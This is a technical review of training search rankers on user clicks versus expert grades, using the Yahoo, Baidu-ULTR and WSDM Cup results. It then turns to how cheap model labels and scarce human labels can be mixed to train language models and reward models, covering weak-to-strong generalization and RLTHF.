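tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that clicks and grades rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only on grades, and Y is the number tied only on clicks. A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no association, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

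| Pairs of documents | Agreement with expert grades (tau-b) |
|---|---|
| Both clicked | 0.20 |
| At least one clicked | 0.35 |
| Click counts at least 100 apart | 0.62 |
| Click counts more than 500 apart | about 0.7 |

Without ties, a tau-b of 0.20 would mean that clicks and grades put 60 per cent of pairs in the same order, and a tau-b of 0.7 would mean 85 per cent. Given the figure in the first row, few engineers would replace experts with clicks.

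Dou and colleagues then trained one ranker on each kind of label, using between 100 and 10,000 queries, and tested both on 1,000 other queries. They measured normalised DCG for the top five documents, based on expert grades, and tau-b between each ranker's order and the order by number of clicks. The click-trained ranker scored higher on both measures at every training set size. Its higher tau-b is unsurprising, but DCG should have favoured the expert-trained ranker. The click-trained ranker also had fewer preferences to learn from, about 5 million against 9.5 million.

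The unclicked documents help to explain this. A typical training query had about 7 clicked documents and 51 unclicked ones, so most of the click preferences probably compared a clicked document with an unclicked one. Experts had usually given the unclicked documents lower grades, and leaving them out of training made the ranker worse. Clicks were therefore a fairly good guide to which documents belonged near the top, but a poor one for ordering the clicked documents. The expert-trained ranker was similarly helped by treating 20 unjudged documents per query as bad results, which worked about as well as any number the researchers tried.

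The advantage of clicks also depended on the query. Dou and colleagues sorted queries by *click entropy*, which is low when nearly everyone clicks the same result, as for "youtube", and high when users spread their clicks over many results, as for "photos". The click-trained ranker outperformed the expert-trained one most clearly on queries with very low or very high entropy. For high-entropy queries, one expert has to guess what people want, while the click log combines the choices of many users. Low-entropy queries are easy for experts to grade, but Dou and colleagues suggest that the grades provide too few difficult comparisons to train a good ranker.

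Fake clicks did little damage. For half of the training queries, the researchers picked one unclicked document at random and gave it 100 million clicks. Normalised DCG fell by only 0.005, and the click-trained ranker stayed ahead. Their conversion rule limited the harm because it produces the same preferences whether a document has one extra click or 100 million. Choosing the documents at random also helped, since they had no common feature for the ranker to learn. The test didn't cover systematic errors, such as those a spammer would create by promoting one kind of site.

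### Why the most reliable pairs were not enough

Dou and colleagues found that their ranker got worse as they raised the minimum gap in click counts for training pairs, even though pairs with large gaps agree much better with experts. Part of the reason was the loss of data, since only about 253,000 of the 4.9 million pairs had a gap of more than 500. They therefore formed three groups of roughly equal size, with gaps of 10 to 25, 26 to 99, and 100 or more. Agreement with experts rose from 0.31 to 0.39 to 0.62 across the groups, but the group with the largest gaps produced the worst ranker.

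A pair of pages with a huge gap in clicks is usually easy to rank, such as a company's official site and a page that barely mentions the company. Under the loss function described earlier, such pairs are nearly useless once the ranker has learned the basics. If the ranker already scores the right page 5 points higher, the probability P is 0.993 and the loss is 0.007, so training on the pair hardly changes any weight. The ranker learns more from two decent pages with similar click counts, even though click labels are wrong more often for those pairs.

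Dong, Chang and colleagues (2009), in *Empirical Exploitation of Click Data for Task Specific Ranking*, found that a small number of reliable pairs did help in one case at Yahoo. They used two rules to form pairs from clicks. When most users click a result and ignore the one directly below it, the two results form a "skip-next" pair, which confirms the existing order. When most users ignore a result and click one further down, the two form a "skip-above" pair, which contradicts that order. Yahoo's editors then graded a sample of each kind.

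| Kind of click preference | Editors agreed | Editors saw a tie | Editors disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-next | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| Skip-above | 44% | 38% | 18% |

The 70 per cent agreement with the editors is less impressive because Yahoo's ranker had already put the better page first in many cases, and users tend to click the upper of two results. Assuming that the upper result in each neighbouring pair was better, without using any clicks, would also have matched the editors fairly often. Skip-above pairs contain more new information because they point to possible mistakes in the ranking, but more of them are wrong.

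Dong and colleagues tested the preferences on queries of three or more words. They scored each ranker by the normalised DCG of its top five results, calculated from editors' grades.

| Training labels | Normalised DCG |
|---|---|
| Skip-above pairs only | 0.679 |
| Editors' grades only | 0.781 |
| Skip-next pairs only | 0.783 |
| Editors' grades and skip-above pairs | 0.799 |
| Editors' grades and skip-next pairs | 0.800 |

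Clicks alone matched the editors' grades, and combining the two was better than either. The gains may be somewhat inflated, since there were only 193 test queries and each figure for clicks is the best result from six amounts of click data. Adding just the 5,000 or 10,000 most reliable skip-next pairs helped most, and adding more brought in more errors. The good result with skip-above pairs also used only the top 5,000. This differs from what Dou and colleagues found, probably because the editors' grades already supplied the close comparisons that the reliable click pairs lacked.

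### Baidu's clicks against BM25

Baidu's public dataset, Baidu-ULTR, allowed outside researchers to do similar work on a far larger scale. It contains sessions from April 2022 and expert grades for 7,008 queries. Zou and colleagues, who released it, tried four corrections for position bias and found that overall none did significantly better than training on raw clicks. Hager and colleagues found that putting the expert-graded documents in random order gave a DCG of 6.69 for the top ten, higher than any score in the original experiments.

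They therefore rebuilt the experiments. They removed placeholder entries, such as boxes listing what other people searched for, which made up about a fifth of the data. They also estimated position bias from Baidu's own clicks, rather than using fixed values from a software library as the original experiments had. Four estimation methods gave similar results, all showing a strong bias towards the top positions. They then trained small rankers on 1.8 million sessions and six language models from scratch on 512 million documents each. They evaluated all of these models against the expert grades.

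The simplest baseline was *BM25*, a formula that needs no training and scores a page by how often the query's words occur on it. It gives rare words more weight, adds less for each repetition than for the one before, and adjusts for page length.

| Ranker | DCG for the top ten |
|---|---|
| Random order | 6.69 |
| Language model, one result at a time, raw clicks | 7.25 |
| Language model, whole page, inverse propensity weighting | 7.45 |
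| Language model, whole page, raw clicks | 8.48 |
| Best small ranker on word-matching features | 7.81 |
| Best small ranker on language-model features | 8.23 |
| BM25 | 9.54 |

The corrections improved click prediction, as intended, in every ranker that predicts click probabilities. But they didn't reliably improve rankings as measured by expert grades. For the small rankers, they made little difference and sometimes made the rankings worse. For the language models, the correction in the table lowered DCG by about a point compared with raw clicks.

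The loss function mattered more than the correction. A "pointwise" loss trains a model to predict whether a user clicked each result, while a "listwise" loss trains it to predict which of the results on the page the user clicked. Switching from a pointwise to a listwise loss raised the language model's DCG from 7.25 to 8.48. Even so, BM25 beat every model that Hager and colleagues trained on clicks. The small rankers on word-matching features ended up well below BM25 even though its score was one of their inputs, so training on clicks produced worse rankings than sorting by that score alone.

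### The WSDM Cup

Other teams had worked on the same data in the WSDM Cup of 2023, which had two tasks. In one, entrants could train only on clicks and could use the expert-graded validation queries only to check their models. In the other, they could train on clicks and then fine-tune on expert grades. The same three groups took the top places in both tasks, and the table gives their DCG for the top ten results, measured on the competition's hidden test grades.

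| Group | Clicks only | Clicks, then expert grades |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10.14 | 12.17 |
| Tsinghua University | 9.91 | 10.04 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 9.80 | 9.83 |

*THUIR at WSDM Cup 2023 Task 1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which describes Tsinghua's entry, reports that untuned BM25 scored 9.42 in the clicks-only task. Tencent's winning entry therefore beat BM25 with click-trained models, so the failure that Hager and colleagues found applies to the models they trained, not to every possible use of Baidu's clicks. *Multi-Feature Integration for Perception-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes Tencent's method. Tencent's team corrected for a result's position, how tall it was on the page and how often it scrolled off the screen. This raised a single model's DCG from 9.64 to 10.25 on their validation queries. They then combined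 ten models.

The other two results in that column are weaker evidence about clicks. Tsinghua's best entry combined 18 features, such as variants of BM25 and the distance between the query's words on the page, with weights set on expert-graded validation queries. It left out the group's click-trained language model, which had lowered the score. The entry came second in a contest about learning from clicks, but in effect it used word matching and a few expert grades. The Academy's entry, described in *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, combined clicks with word-matching features.

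Expert grades helped Tencent a great deal in the second task, if the two tasks' test queries were of similar difficulty. In *Pretraining De-Biased Language Model with Large-scale Click Logs for Document Ranking*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained several language models on clicks and fine-tuned them on the grades. One model scored 11.95 after 590,000 training steps on clicks, and another of the same size scored 11.96 after 1.7 million. The extra training added almost nothing, as one would expect once the remaining error is mostly systematic. A model with half as many layers scored 11.32 despite even more click training. Tencent published no score for the same network without click training, so it is unclear how much of the 12.17 came from clicks.

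The Tsinghua entry in this task, described in *Towards Better Web Search Performance* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and the Academy's entry gained little over the clicks-only scores. The fourth and fifth teams scored 8.02 and 7.31. Having both kinds of label evidently did not guarantee a good ranker.

### Testing the explanations

Faulty software accounts for some of the worst results. Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua found that a model trained with the organisers' code stopped improving at a DCG of about 7, although it kept getting better at predicting clicks. They suspected that automatically converting the code from one programming framework to another had introduced a bug, since another version didn't have the problem. Hager and colleagues raised DCG from 6.11 to 7.55, with the same simple loss on raw clicks, by using features from their own language model instead of the released one.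 But bugs can't easily explain why Hager and colleagues' best models lost to BM25. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble Ranking Model with Multiple Pretraining Strategies for Web Search*, the Academy's entry in the second task, independently found that their language models couldn't beat BM25 when trained on clicks alone, with or without corrections.

A more convincing explanation is that users and experts saw different documents. Sun and colleagues report that Baidu's click log covers only the top ten results, while experts graded the top 30 and then every thirtieth result down to number 990. A click-trained ranker therefore learns to choose among ten pages that Baidu already ranked highly, but then has to sort a list with many poor pages. BM25 is well suited to that list because many of the poor pages probably don't contain the query's words.

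This selection can also teach a ranker to undervalue word matching. Suppose half of all pages match the query's words and, independently, half come from trusted sites. A page's relevance is 0.1, plus 0.3 if it matches and 0.4 if its site is trusted. Across all pages, those that match have an average relevance of 0.6 and the others 0.3. Now suppose the search engine shows only pages that match or come from a trusted site. The matching pages it shows still average 0.6, but every shown page without a match is from a trusted site, so these average 0.5. A match then appears to add 0.1 instead of 0.3. A ranker given data on which sites were trusted could recover the right value, but Baidu's public data lack many of the signals that its own ranker uses. This could be why rankers with BM25 as an input did worse than BM25 itself.

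Two experiments support the selection explanation. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, added clearly irrelevant documents to the training data of click-trained models. The models became better at separating relevant documents from irrelevant ones and at ordering the relevant ones. In the 2008 study, the training data included dozens of unclicked documents for each query, which improved the click-trained ranker. These unclicked documents may be the main reason clicks worked so much better there than at Baidu.

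The mix of queries is another possible cause. Only 12.7 per cent of the expert-graded queries occur in the 1.8 million sessions that Hager and colleagues used for their small rankers, and these queries make up less than 0.1 per cent of that training data. The overlap with all 1.2 billion sessions must be higher. Low overlap can't be the whole explanation, because Dou and colleagues also tested on queries that were absent from training, and training on clicks still gave better results. The number of clicks per query seems more important. In Dou and colleagues' data, 7,646 of the 10,000 training queries had at least 25 clicks, so many users contributed to each preference. By contrast, the 1.8 million Baidu sessions contain 1.4 million different queries, about 1.3 sessions per query. A ranker can still average out random clicks by learning from similar queries, but only if it can identify which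 queries are similar.

Results by query frequency fit this. Zou and colleagues found that one of their corrections did beat raw clicks on the most frequent queries. Yu and colleagues later found that training on clicks worked better than training on a language model's labels for frequent queries, but worse for medium-frequency and rare ones. Only 1,092 of the 4,701 different queries in the competition's expert-graded data are frequent, according to Sun and colleagues.

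The last explanation is that users and experts want different things, which would explain why click prediction improved without ranking improving. In Yahoo's local search, too, each ranker had done better on its own kind of label. But the targets cannot always differ this much, because in 2008 clicks beat expert grades on the experts' own measure. At Baidu, the difference in targets is also hard to separate from the difference in documents. Users choose among ten pages that mostly match the query's words, so their clicks depend on other qualities, such as a site's reputation. Experts also grade results from much further down the list, where word matching makes a large difference. Even if users and experts agreed about every page, a ranker trained only on the top ten could score poorly on the full range. Separating the two causes would require clicks and expert grades for the same queries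 and the same displayed pages, which Hager and colleagues ask for.

*Pre-trained Language Model based Ranking in Baidu Search* (2021) describes how Baidu's engineers trained their own ranking model without relying on raw clicks. They had people grade 70,000 query-document pairs for which they also had detailed records of user behaviour. They then trained a set of decision trees to predict the grade from the behaviour, applied the trees to the much larger log, and trained the ranking model on the predicted grades. A fairly small number of human grades thus determined how to interpret clicks and other behaviour across the whole log.

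### Two-tower models and the ranker that collected the clicks

More recent work asks whether a good search engine makes its own click log less useful for training. The question concerns *two-tower models*, which companies commonly use to correct for position bias. One network, the relevance tower, scores the page from its content, and the other, the bias tower, scores the position. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum to the chance of a click:

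P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−(position score + relevance score))

After training, engineers discard the bias tower and rank by relevance alone. Earlier studies had reported that clicks collected from a more accurate search engine produced a worse ranker. If so, a company that kept improving its search engine would collect clicks that were less and less useful for training.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, separate two possible causes. The first is that the data may not determine the answer. Suppose page A always appears first and gets clicks in 50 per cent of searches, while page B always appears second and gets clicks in 27 per cent. The relevance and position scores then add up to 0 for A and −1 for B. It may be that the pages are equally relevant and second place lowers the score by one point, or that position has no effect and B is one point less relevant.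 Both explanations predict the same clicks, so more searches of this kind can't show which is right.

The ambiguity disappears if one of the pages sometimes appears in the other position. A chain of such swaps connecting all the positions is enough, even if some pairs of positions are never swapped directly. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke prove that the model can also approximately resolve the ambiguity without any swaps if pages with similar features appear in different positions and have similar relevance.

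The second cause is an incomplete model of the user. Suppose first place really adds 1 to the score compared with second place. The search engine also tends to put trusted sites first, which adds another 0.5 on average, but the relevance tower has no input for which sites are trusted. The model therefore attributes the whole gap of about 1.5 to position. It underestimates the relevance of pages in first place and the value of the features they share. The error grows as the search engine improves, because a better engine sorts pages more strictly by such hidden qualities.

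Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke show that the search engine's ranking causes no bias if the model describes users correctly. They attribute much of the decline in earlier studies to models that described users incorrectly and to flaws in how those studies simulated the search engine. They also propose weighting the training examples to compensate for the search engine's uneven placement of documents across positions, which reduces the bias in their tests. Their evidence comes from simulations, so it doesn't prove what happened at Baidu.

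The close agreement between four estimates of position bias makes it unlikely that Baidu's data left the size of the bias undetermined. An incomplete model is a more plausible explanation. Tencent's gain from including the height of a result indicates that position alone was not enough. Users also differ, and a single number per position averages over their differences. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) estimated position bias separately for 5,168 users of a commercial search engine. Some mostly looked at the first result, others read far down the page, and some seemed to prefer positions in the middle.

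### Language models as relevance assessors

Language models can grade pages that no user has seen, which clicks cannot do. Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, to label about 2.6 million query-document pairs from search logs. The model graded them from 0 to 4, using the same kind of guidelines that human annotators follow. On eight processors, grading each document separately took 52 hours and cost about $333, at the quoted rental price of 80 cents per processor-hour. Grading all of a query's results together took 7.6 hours and cost about $49. Grading them together also produced the best rankers of the four labelling methods they tried, which included asking the model to sort the results or to pick out the relevant ones.

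The rankers trained on the language model's labels were better than the click-trained ones at matching the meaning of a query to a page and at rejecting irrelevant pages. The click-trained rankers made better use of signals about the page itself, such as how many other sites link to it. Adding clearly irrelevant documents to the training data helped the click-trained rankers but could make the others worse at distinguishing degrees of relevance.

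Yu and colleagues therefore combined the two sources. In one version, they trained first on the language model's labels, then alternated between clicks for frequent queries and the language model's labels for the rest. In another, they trained on both at once and changed the weight of each source with the query's frequency. Both improved rankings for queries of all frequencies, and the second did better. Unlike a single fixed weight, this avoids treating clicks on a query with thousands of users like clicks on a query with one.

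The case for replacing human assessors altogether is that a model can be cheaper and more accurate, as GPT-4 was than Microsoft's employees at Bing. A model can also grade every result that a new ranker returns, so engineers would no longer have to treat unjudged pages as irrelevant when they calculate DCG.

One objection is that a language model's systematic mistakes differ between setups, so a correction measured for one model and prompt may not suit another. Thomas and colleagues found GPT-4 stricter than trained assessors, but Yu and colleagues list the opposite error, labelling irrelevant pages as relevant, as the main difficulty with language-model labels.

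A document's position in the prompt can also affect how a language model labels it. Yu and colleagues note that models may overlook documents in the middle of a long prompt. In their study, they listed documents in the order the search engine showed them, because a model tends to give better labels when good documents come first. This may make the labels more accurate, but it could also let the search engine's ranking influence labels that are supposed to be independent of it.

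A page's text also doesn't fully show whether people trust the site. If a language model had graded Baidu's test queries, it might have missed some of the qualities that click-trained rankers pick up, which could have made those rankers look even worse.

Replacing human assessors with a language model is riskier for testing a ranker than for training it. Suppose the model overrates pages that repeat the query in every heading. A ranker trained on its labels will move those pages up. If the same model then grades the results, it will overrate the pages again, and the ranker will appear to have improved. A different language model would be a better check only if it didn't overrate the same pages. Human grades can reveal the mistake because people are less likely to make the same one. In the Baidu experiments, every correction improved click prediction, but grades from outside the click log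 showed that the rankings often hadn't improved.

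## Experiments that mix cheap and expert labels for language models

A search company mostly has to work with the labels it already owns, but researchers who fine-tune language models can vary the mix. For example, they can buy more correct labels, add errors on purpose, or choose which items a person sees. Most of these experiments use a fixed set of items, so the model in training doesn't produce the answers that get labelled next. The cheap labels usually come from other models instead of users.

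### How to spend a labelling budget

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies how to divide a fixed budget between correct labels and cheaper, weak ones. Mallen and Belrose turned standard language tests into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given answer to a science question is right. Correct labels came from the tests' answer keys and cost 1 unit each. Weak labels came from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and cost 0.1 units each. The researchers then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on a separate set of correct labels. This is the same order as training a ranker on clicks and then fine-tuning it on expert grades.

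On average over five tests, it was best to buy only weak labels with a budget of up to 64 units, a mixture of weak and correct labels with 256 to 512 units, and only correct labels with about 1,024 units or more.

When the budget is very small, the model learns more about the task from ten weak labels than from one correct label, even though some of the weak labels are wrong. Once it has learned most of what it can from weak labels, correct labels are a better purchase. If the budget is large enough to complete the training on correct labels alone, there is no reason to buy weak ones.

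The table gives the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three of the tests. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In the last column, the prompt for each question included two example questions with answers.

| Budget | Weak share of labels in the best mix | Accuracy | Accuracy with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
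| 1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

On these three tests, weak labels took roughly half the money in the best mix at a budget of 257 units, and about 4 per cent at 1,025 units. The learning theory described earlier predicts an abrupt switch from cheap labels alone to expert labels alone, but here both were worth buying over a range of budgets.

The two examples in the prompt provided some of the same benefit as the weak labels. When Mallen and Belrose priced weak labels at half as much as correct ones, no mix that 257 units could buy scored above 63 per cent without the examples, so 257 correct labels alone can't have scored higher. Weak labels at a tenth of the price raised the score to 77 per cent. With the examples, correct labels alone reached 73 per cent, although the results varied a lot between runs, and weak labels added only about four points. The quality of the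 training labels mattered a great deal, but whether the examples in the prompt had correct answers made little difference.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On the MMLU exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92 per cent accuracy with ten correct labels, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so weak labels were not worth buying for it at any budget. Model size may not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's post-training may have made these questions especially easy for GPT-4o mini. If the trend holds for today's much larger models, weak labels will be useful only at very small budgets on tasks like these.

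The budgets also leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model that produced the weak labels. Anyone with that many correct labels would already be well past the number above which it is best to use correct labels alone. The experiment therefore applies better to cheap labels from another source, such as a general-purpose model or users, than to labels from a model trained specially for the task.

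All the tasks have known answers, and Mallen and Belrose think the large model learned most of those answers in pre-training. A few dozen labelled questions are often enough for it to answer unrelated ones. On tasks that need knowledge it didn't get from pre-training, such as judging whether a flower shop is a good recommendation in a particular neighbourhood, the model may have to learn that knowledge from the labels. The budgets at which each kind of label is best could then be much higher.

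### Learning from a weaker model's labels

The model in the table above reached 70 or 75 per cent accuracy with weak labels alone. A large model can even become more accurate than the labels it learned from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using models from the GPT-4 family. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models in place of the human supervisors.

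They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, and trained another copy of the large model on correct labels for comparison. Their measure is the share of the gap that the large model recovers:

share recovered = (trained on weak labels − weak model) / (trained on correct labels − weak model)

In one of their image experiments, the weak model classified 56.6 per cent of photographs correctly. The strong model reached 74.9 per cent when trained on correct labels and 64.2 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels. Training on the weak model's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 41.5 per cent.

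The results varied widely between tasks. On 22 language tests, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap, though the median was only about 25 per cent when the weakest model supplied the labels. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the weakest labels and above 40 per cent when the two models were closer in size. The third task, training a reward model on ChatGPT's preference data, is the closest to the uses discussed here. On that task, the strong model usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent.

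Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model has already learned much about the task, so the labels are mainly needed to specify what the task is. Their strong models also copied the weak model's mistakes less than smaller models did. But they point out that plain training on unlimited weak labels should make the strong model imitate the weak one perfectly, and it would then recover none of the gap.

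This process had already begun in the reward-model experiments. When the two models differed greatly in size, accuracy on correct labels rose and then fell before the strong model had gone through the data once. Stopping at the peak would have raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points, and by about 15 on the language tests. The researchers call using correct labels this way cheating, because their method is meant for tasks where nobody has them. For a company with a small set of expert labels, deciding when to stop training on cheap labels is a good use of that set.

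They also tried adding a term to the loss that rewards the strong model for keeping its confident predictions when they contradict the label. On the language tests, this raised the median share recovered with the weakest labels from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. But it slightly hurt the performance of smaller strong models, and Mallen and Belrose later found it not particularly effective with Llama-3 8B. The term can help only if the model's predictions are better than the labels. If the model initially scores long answers higher, the term would strengthen that tendency.

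Training on weak labels can also prepare a model for a small correction. Burns and colleagues compared training methods on some of the language tests. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and leaves the model unchanged.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on correct labels | 72% |
| Whole model on weak labels, then linear probe on correct labels | 78% |
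| Whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Training on weak labels made it easier for the probe to find the right answer in the model's activations, even though some labels were wrong. This supports training on cheap labels first and then on expert labels, and suggests that the second stage can be quite simple.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe to label pairs of chatbot answers, trained language models on those labels, and compared them with models trained on 50,000 original labels or on random ones. Most of the testing used an automated judge, but there was also a small human evaluation with four people. The model trained on the probe's labels beat the one trained on the original labels when both used a method called IPO. With DPO, a more common method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs, it lost to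 the model trained on the original labels but clearly beat the one trained on random labels. Each result comes from 250 comparisons and has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences mean little.

### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues also tested whether a strong model copies some kinds of error more than others. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of a language model that had read science questions. The weak classifier could use only some of the activations, while the strong one could use all of them. The strong classifier could therefore reproduce every mistake the weak one made.

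When the strong classifier learned from the weak classifier's labels, it copied many of the mistakes and was hardly more accurate than the weak classifier. The researchers then flipped correct labels at random until they were exactly as inaccurate as the weak classifier's labels. The strong classifier trained on these became much more accurate than the labels themselves. When the researchers added random flips to a weak classifier's labels, the strong classifier averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it was roughly as accurate as the weak classifier had been before the flips.

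Another experiment compared sets of labels with the same error rate but different errors. In one set, all the wrong labels were on the longest questions. The model learned this pattern much faster than it learned a weak model's ordinary mistakes. When the errors were random, its accuracy often improved throughout training.

They also added a sentence to every question that gave the weak model's answer as somebody's opinion, so the strong model could match its training labels just by repeating that opinion. The average share of the gap it recovered fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. With the extra loss term for confident predictions, the share fell from about 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

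What a model learns from cheap labels depends on whether it can predict the labels' errors from its inputs. A ranker that reads headlines can easily learn which ones attract undeserved clicks, but position bias is less clear-cut. A ranker that isn't given a page's position can't learn its effect directly, but it may learn to favour whatever features the old search engine used to put pages at the top.

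None of these experiments used real clicks, so they don't show how much a language model trained on clicks would improve on them. Small models probably make most of their mistakes on questions that are hard for them, and a larger model may find the right answer simpler to learn than the mistake. Users' errors often have a much simpler cause, which may make them easier to learn. Burns and colleagues raise a similar concern about human raters. Language models learn from so much human writing that they may imitate human errors far better than a small model's errors, so the published results may be too optimistic.

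*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies systematic errors of this kind theoretically. It notes that most earlier studies assumed clean data for the task, while in practice both the weak model and the unlabelled examples often contain misleading patterns. For instance, a model might learn to recognise a disease partly by which hospital's scanner took the image. The paper uses a simplified regression model to work out how such patterns affect what the strong model learns. It finds that they can make training on weak labels fail, and it proposes a remedy.

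### Sending doubtful items to people

In the experiments described so far, the items that got correct labels were chosen at random, but people's time may be better spent on items whose cheap labels are likely to be wrong. Mallen and Belrose tried a simple version of this by training a model on weak labels, then buying correct labels for the items on which its prediction was closest to 50 per cent. With 257 units, this raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent, and with 1,025 units it made no difference. Labellers also can't start until the first stage of training has finished.

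Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, took the idea much further. (The letters stand for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback.) They used two public collections of preference labels. HH-RLHF has 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers, compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and a reward model then learned from those labels. For each pair, the researchers calculated

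score of the answer GPT-4o preferred − score of the other answer

A large positive difference means the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label, so the label stays. If the difference is near zero or negative, the label is doubtful. If it is strongly negative, the method reverses the label. People label pairs from the doubtful range, starting with those closest to the reversed pairs.

The reward model then trains again on the human labels and on the GPT-4o labels it agreed with, and the process repeats. Most of this happens on a random quarter of the data, and the final reward model then labels the full dataset. Xu and colleagues report that the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent on HH-RLHF with human labels for 6 per cent of the data, and from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent on TL;DR with human labels for 7 per cent. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped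 only slightly.

The method repeats each human label four times in the training data and leaves out many of the cheap labels in the doubtful range. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of this method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0 to 87.7 per cent. Without the repetition and filtering, the same number of human labels raised it only to 75.8 per cent, about the same as using no human labels. Repeating each human label eight times instead of four gave worse results, probably because the model began to memorise the labels.

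The researchers also trained language models on each set of labels with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of a model that had not been trained on any preferences. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| Training labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful pairs (RLTHF) | 58.1 | 62.3 |
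| All original human labels | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7 | 60.2 |

The "human" labels in the last row came from the public datasets, with no new labelling. Xu and colleagues considered many of those labels wrong, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25 per cent of HH-RLHF and 20 per cent of TL;DR. They used the result as the correct answers in all their experiments, which changes what the experiment shows.

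After this step, every "human" label matched the preference of one reward model. RLTHF showed that a similar reward model could learn these preferences from a few labels, which is much easier than learning the judgements of real people. Real annotators would also make mistakes, particularly on the doubtful pairs that the method sends them. The reward model that stood in for the annotators had itself needed the full set of human labels. A company therefore can't use the figure of 6 or 7 per cent to work out how many labels it would have to buy.

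The comparison judged by Claude is better evidence, because Claude didn't supply any of the labels. In it, targeted labels clearly beat random ones. But reversing the disputed labels alone raised the result for HH-RLHF from 51.0 to 55.7 per cent, a gain about twice RLTHF's lead over the corrected labels. Much of RLTHF's apparent advantage over human annotation may therefore come from cleaning the labels rather than from choosing them well.

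### When the human labels are doubtful

Xu and colleagues had some reason to distrust the original labels. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in the same HH dataset with the choices of eight leading reward models. For 7 per cent of the pairs, none of the eight models matched the human label, and for another 19 per cent only one to three did.

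They then drew 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement, and had three people judge them again, who could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. When all eight reward models and most of the new annotators contradicted the original label, the researchers attributed the label to a plain mistake in 64 per cent of cases. In one example, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original annotator preferred the answer that suggested board games again.

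Many other disputes had no right answer. Some questions were a matter of taste, and annotators differed on whether helpfulness or avoiding harm mattered more. In the data on harmful requests, the new annotators often found both answers bad. Reversing the label on such a pair only replaces an annotator's arbitrary choice with a reward model's, which is more consistent and therefore easier for the next model to learn.

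Another approach keeps the human labels and accounts for how reliable they are. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adds to the usual preference formula a term for how well an annotator is likely to judge a given answer. An annotator who lacks the knowledge to check a medical claim would then have less influence on how the reward model scores such claims. In the paper's tests, reward models trained this way gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

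### Why some confident labels also need checking

Methods like RLTHF look for mistakes where a reward model disagrees with the cheap labels. This works well for errors the reward model can't learn. But if GPT-4o consistently preferred longer answers, the reward model would learn to prefer them too. It would then agree with GPT-4o on the pairs where a long, worse answer had won, and the method would keep those labels without having a person check them.

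Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the labels that the reward model agrees with most, but these make up less than 0.1 per cent of the data. For HH-RLHF, that is at most about 160 pairs. If 5 per cent of such labels were wrong because of length, people would find about eight errors and still agree with 95 per cent of the labels. The check is meant to find a judge that gets the task badly wrong, so a judge with this error rate would probably pass.

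Researchers can avoid this blind spot by giving every item some chance of a human label. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) applies this approach to chatbot comparisons. It calculates each comparison's probability of being labelled, partly from an automated judge's predictions, and lowers it for comparisons that cost more to label. It then scales the probabilities to fit the budget and uses them to draw comparisons at random.

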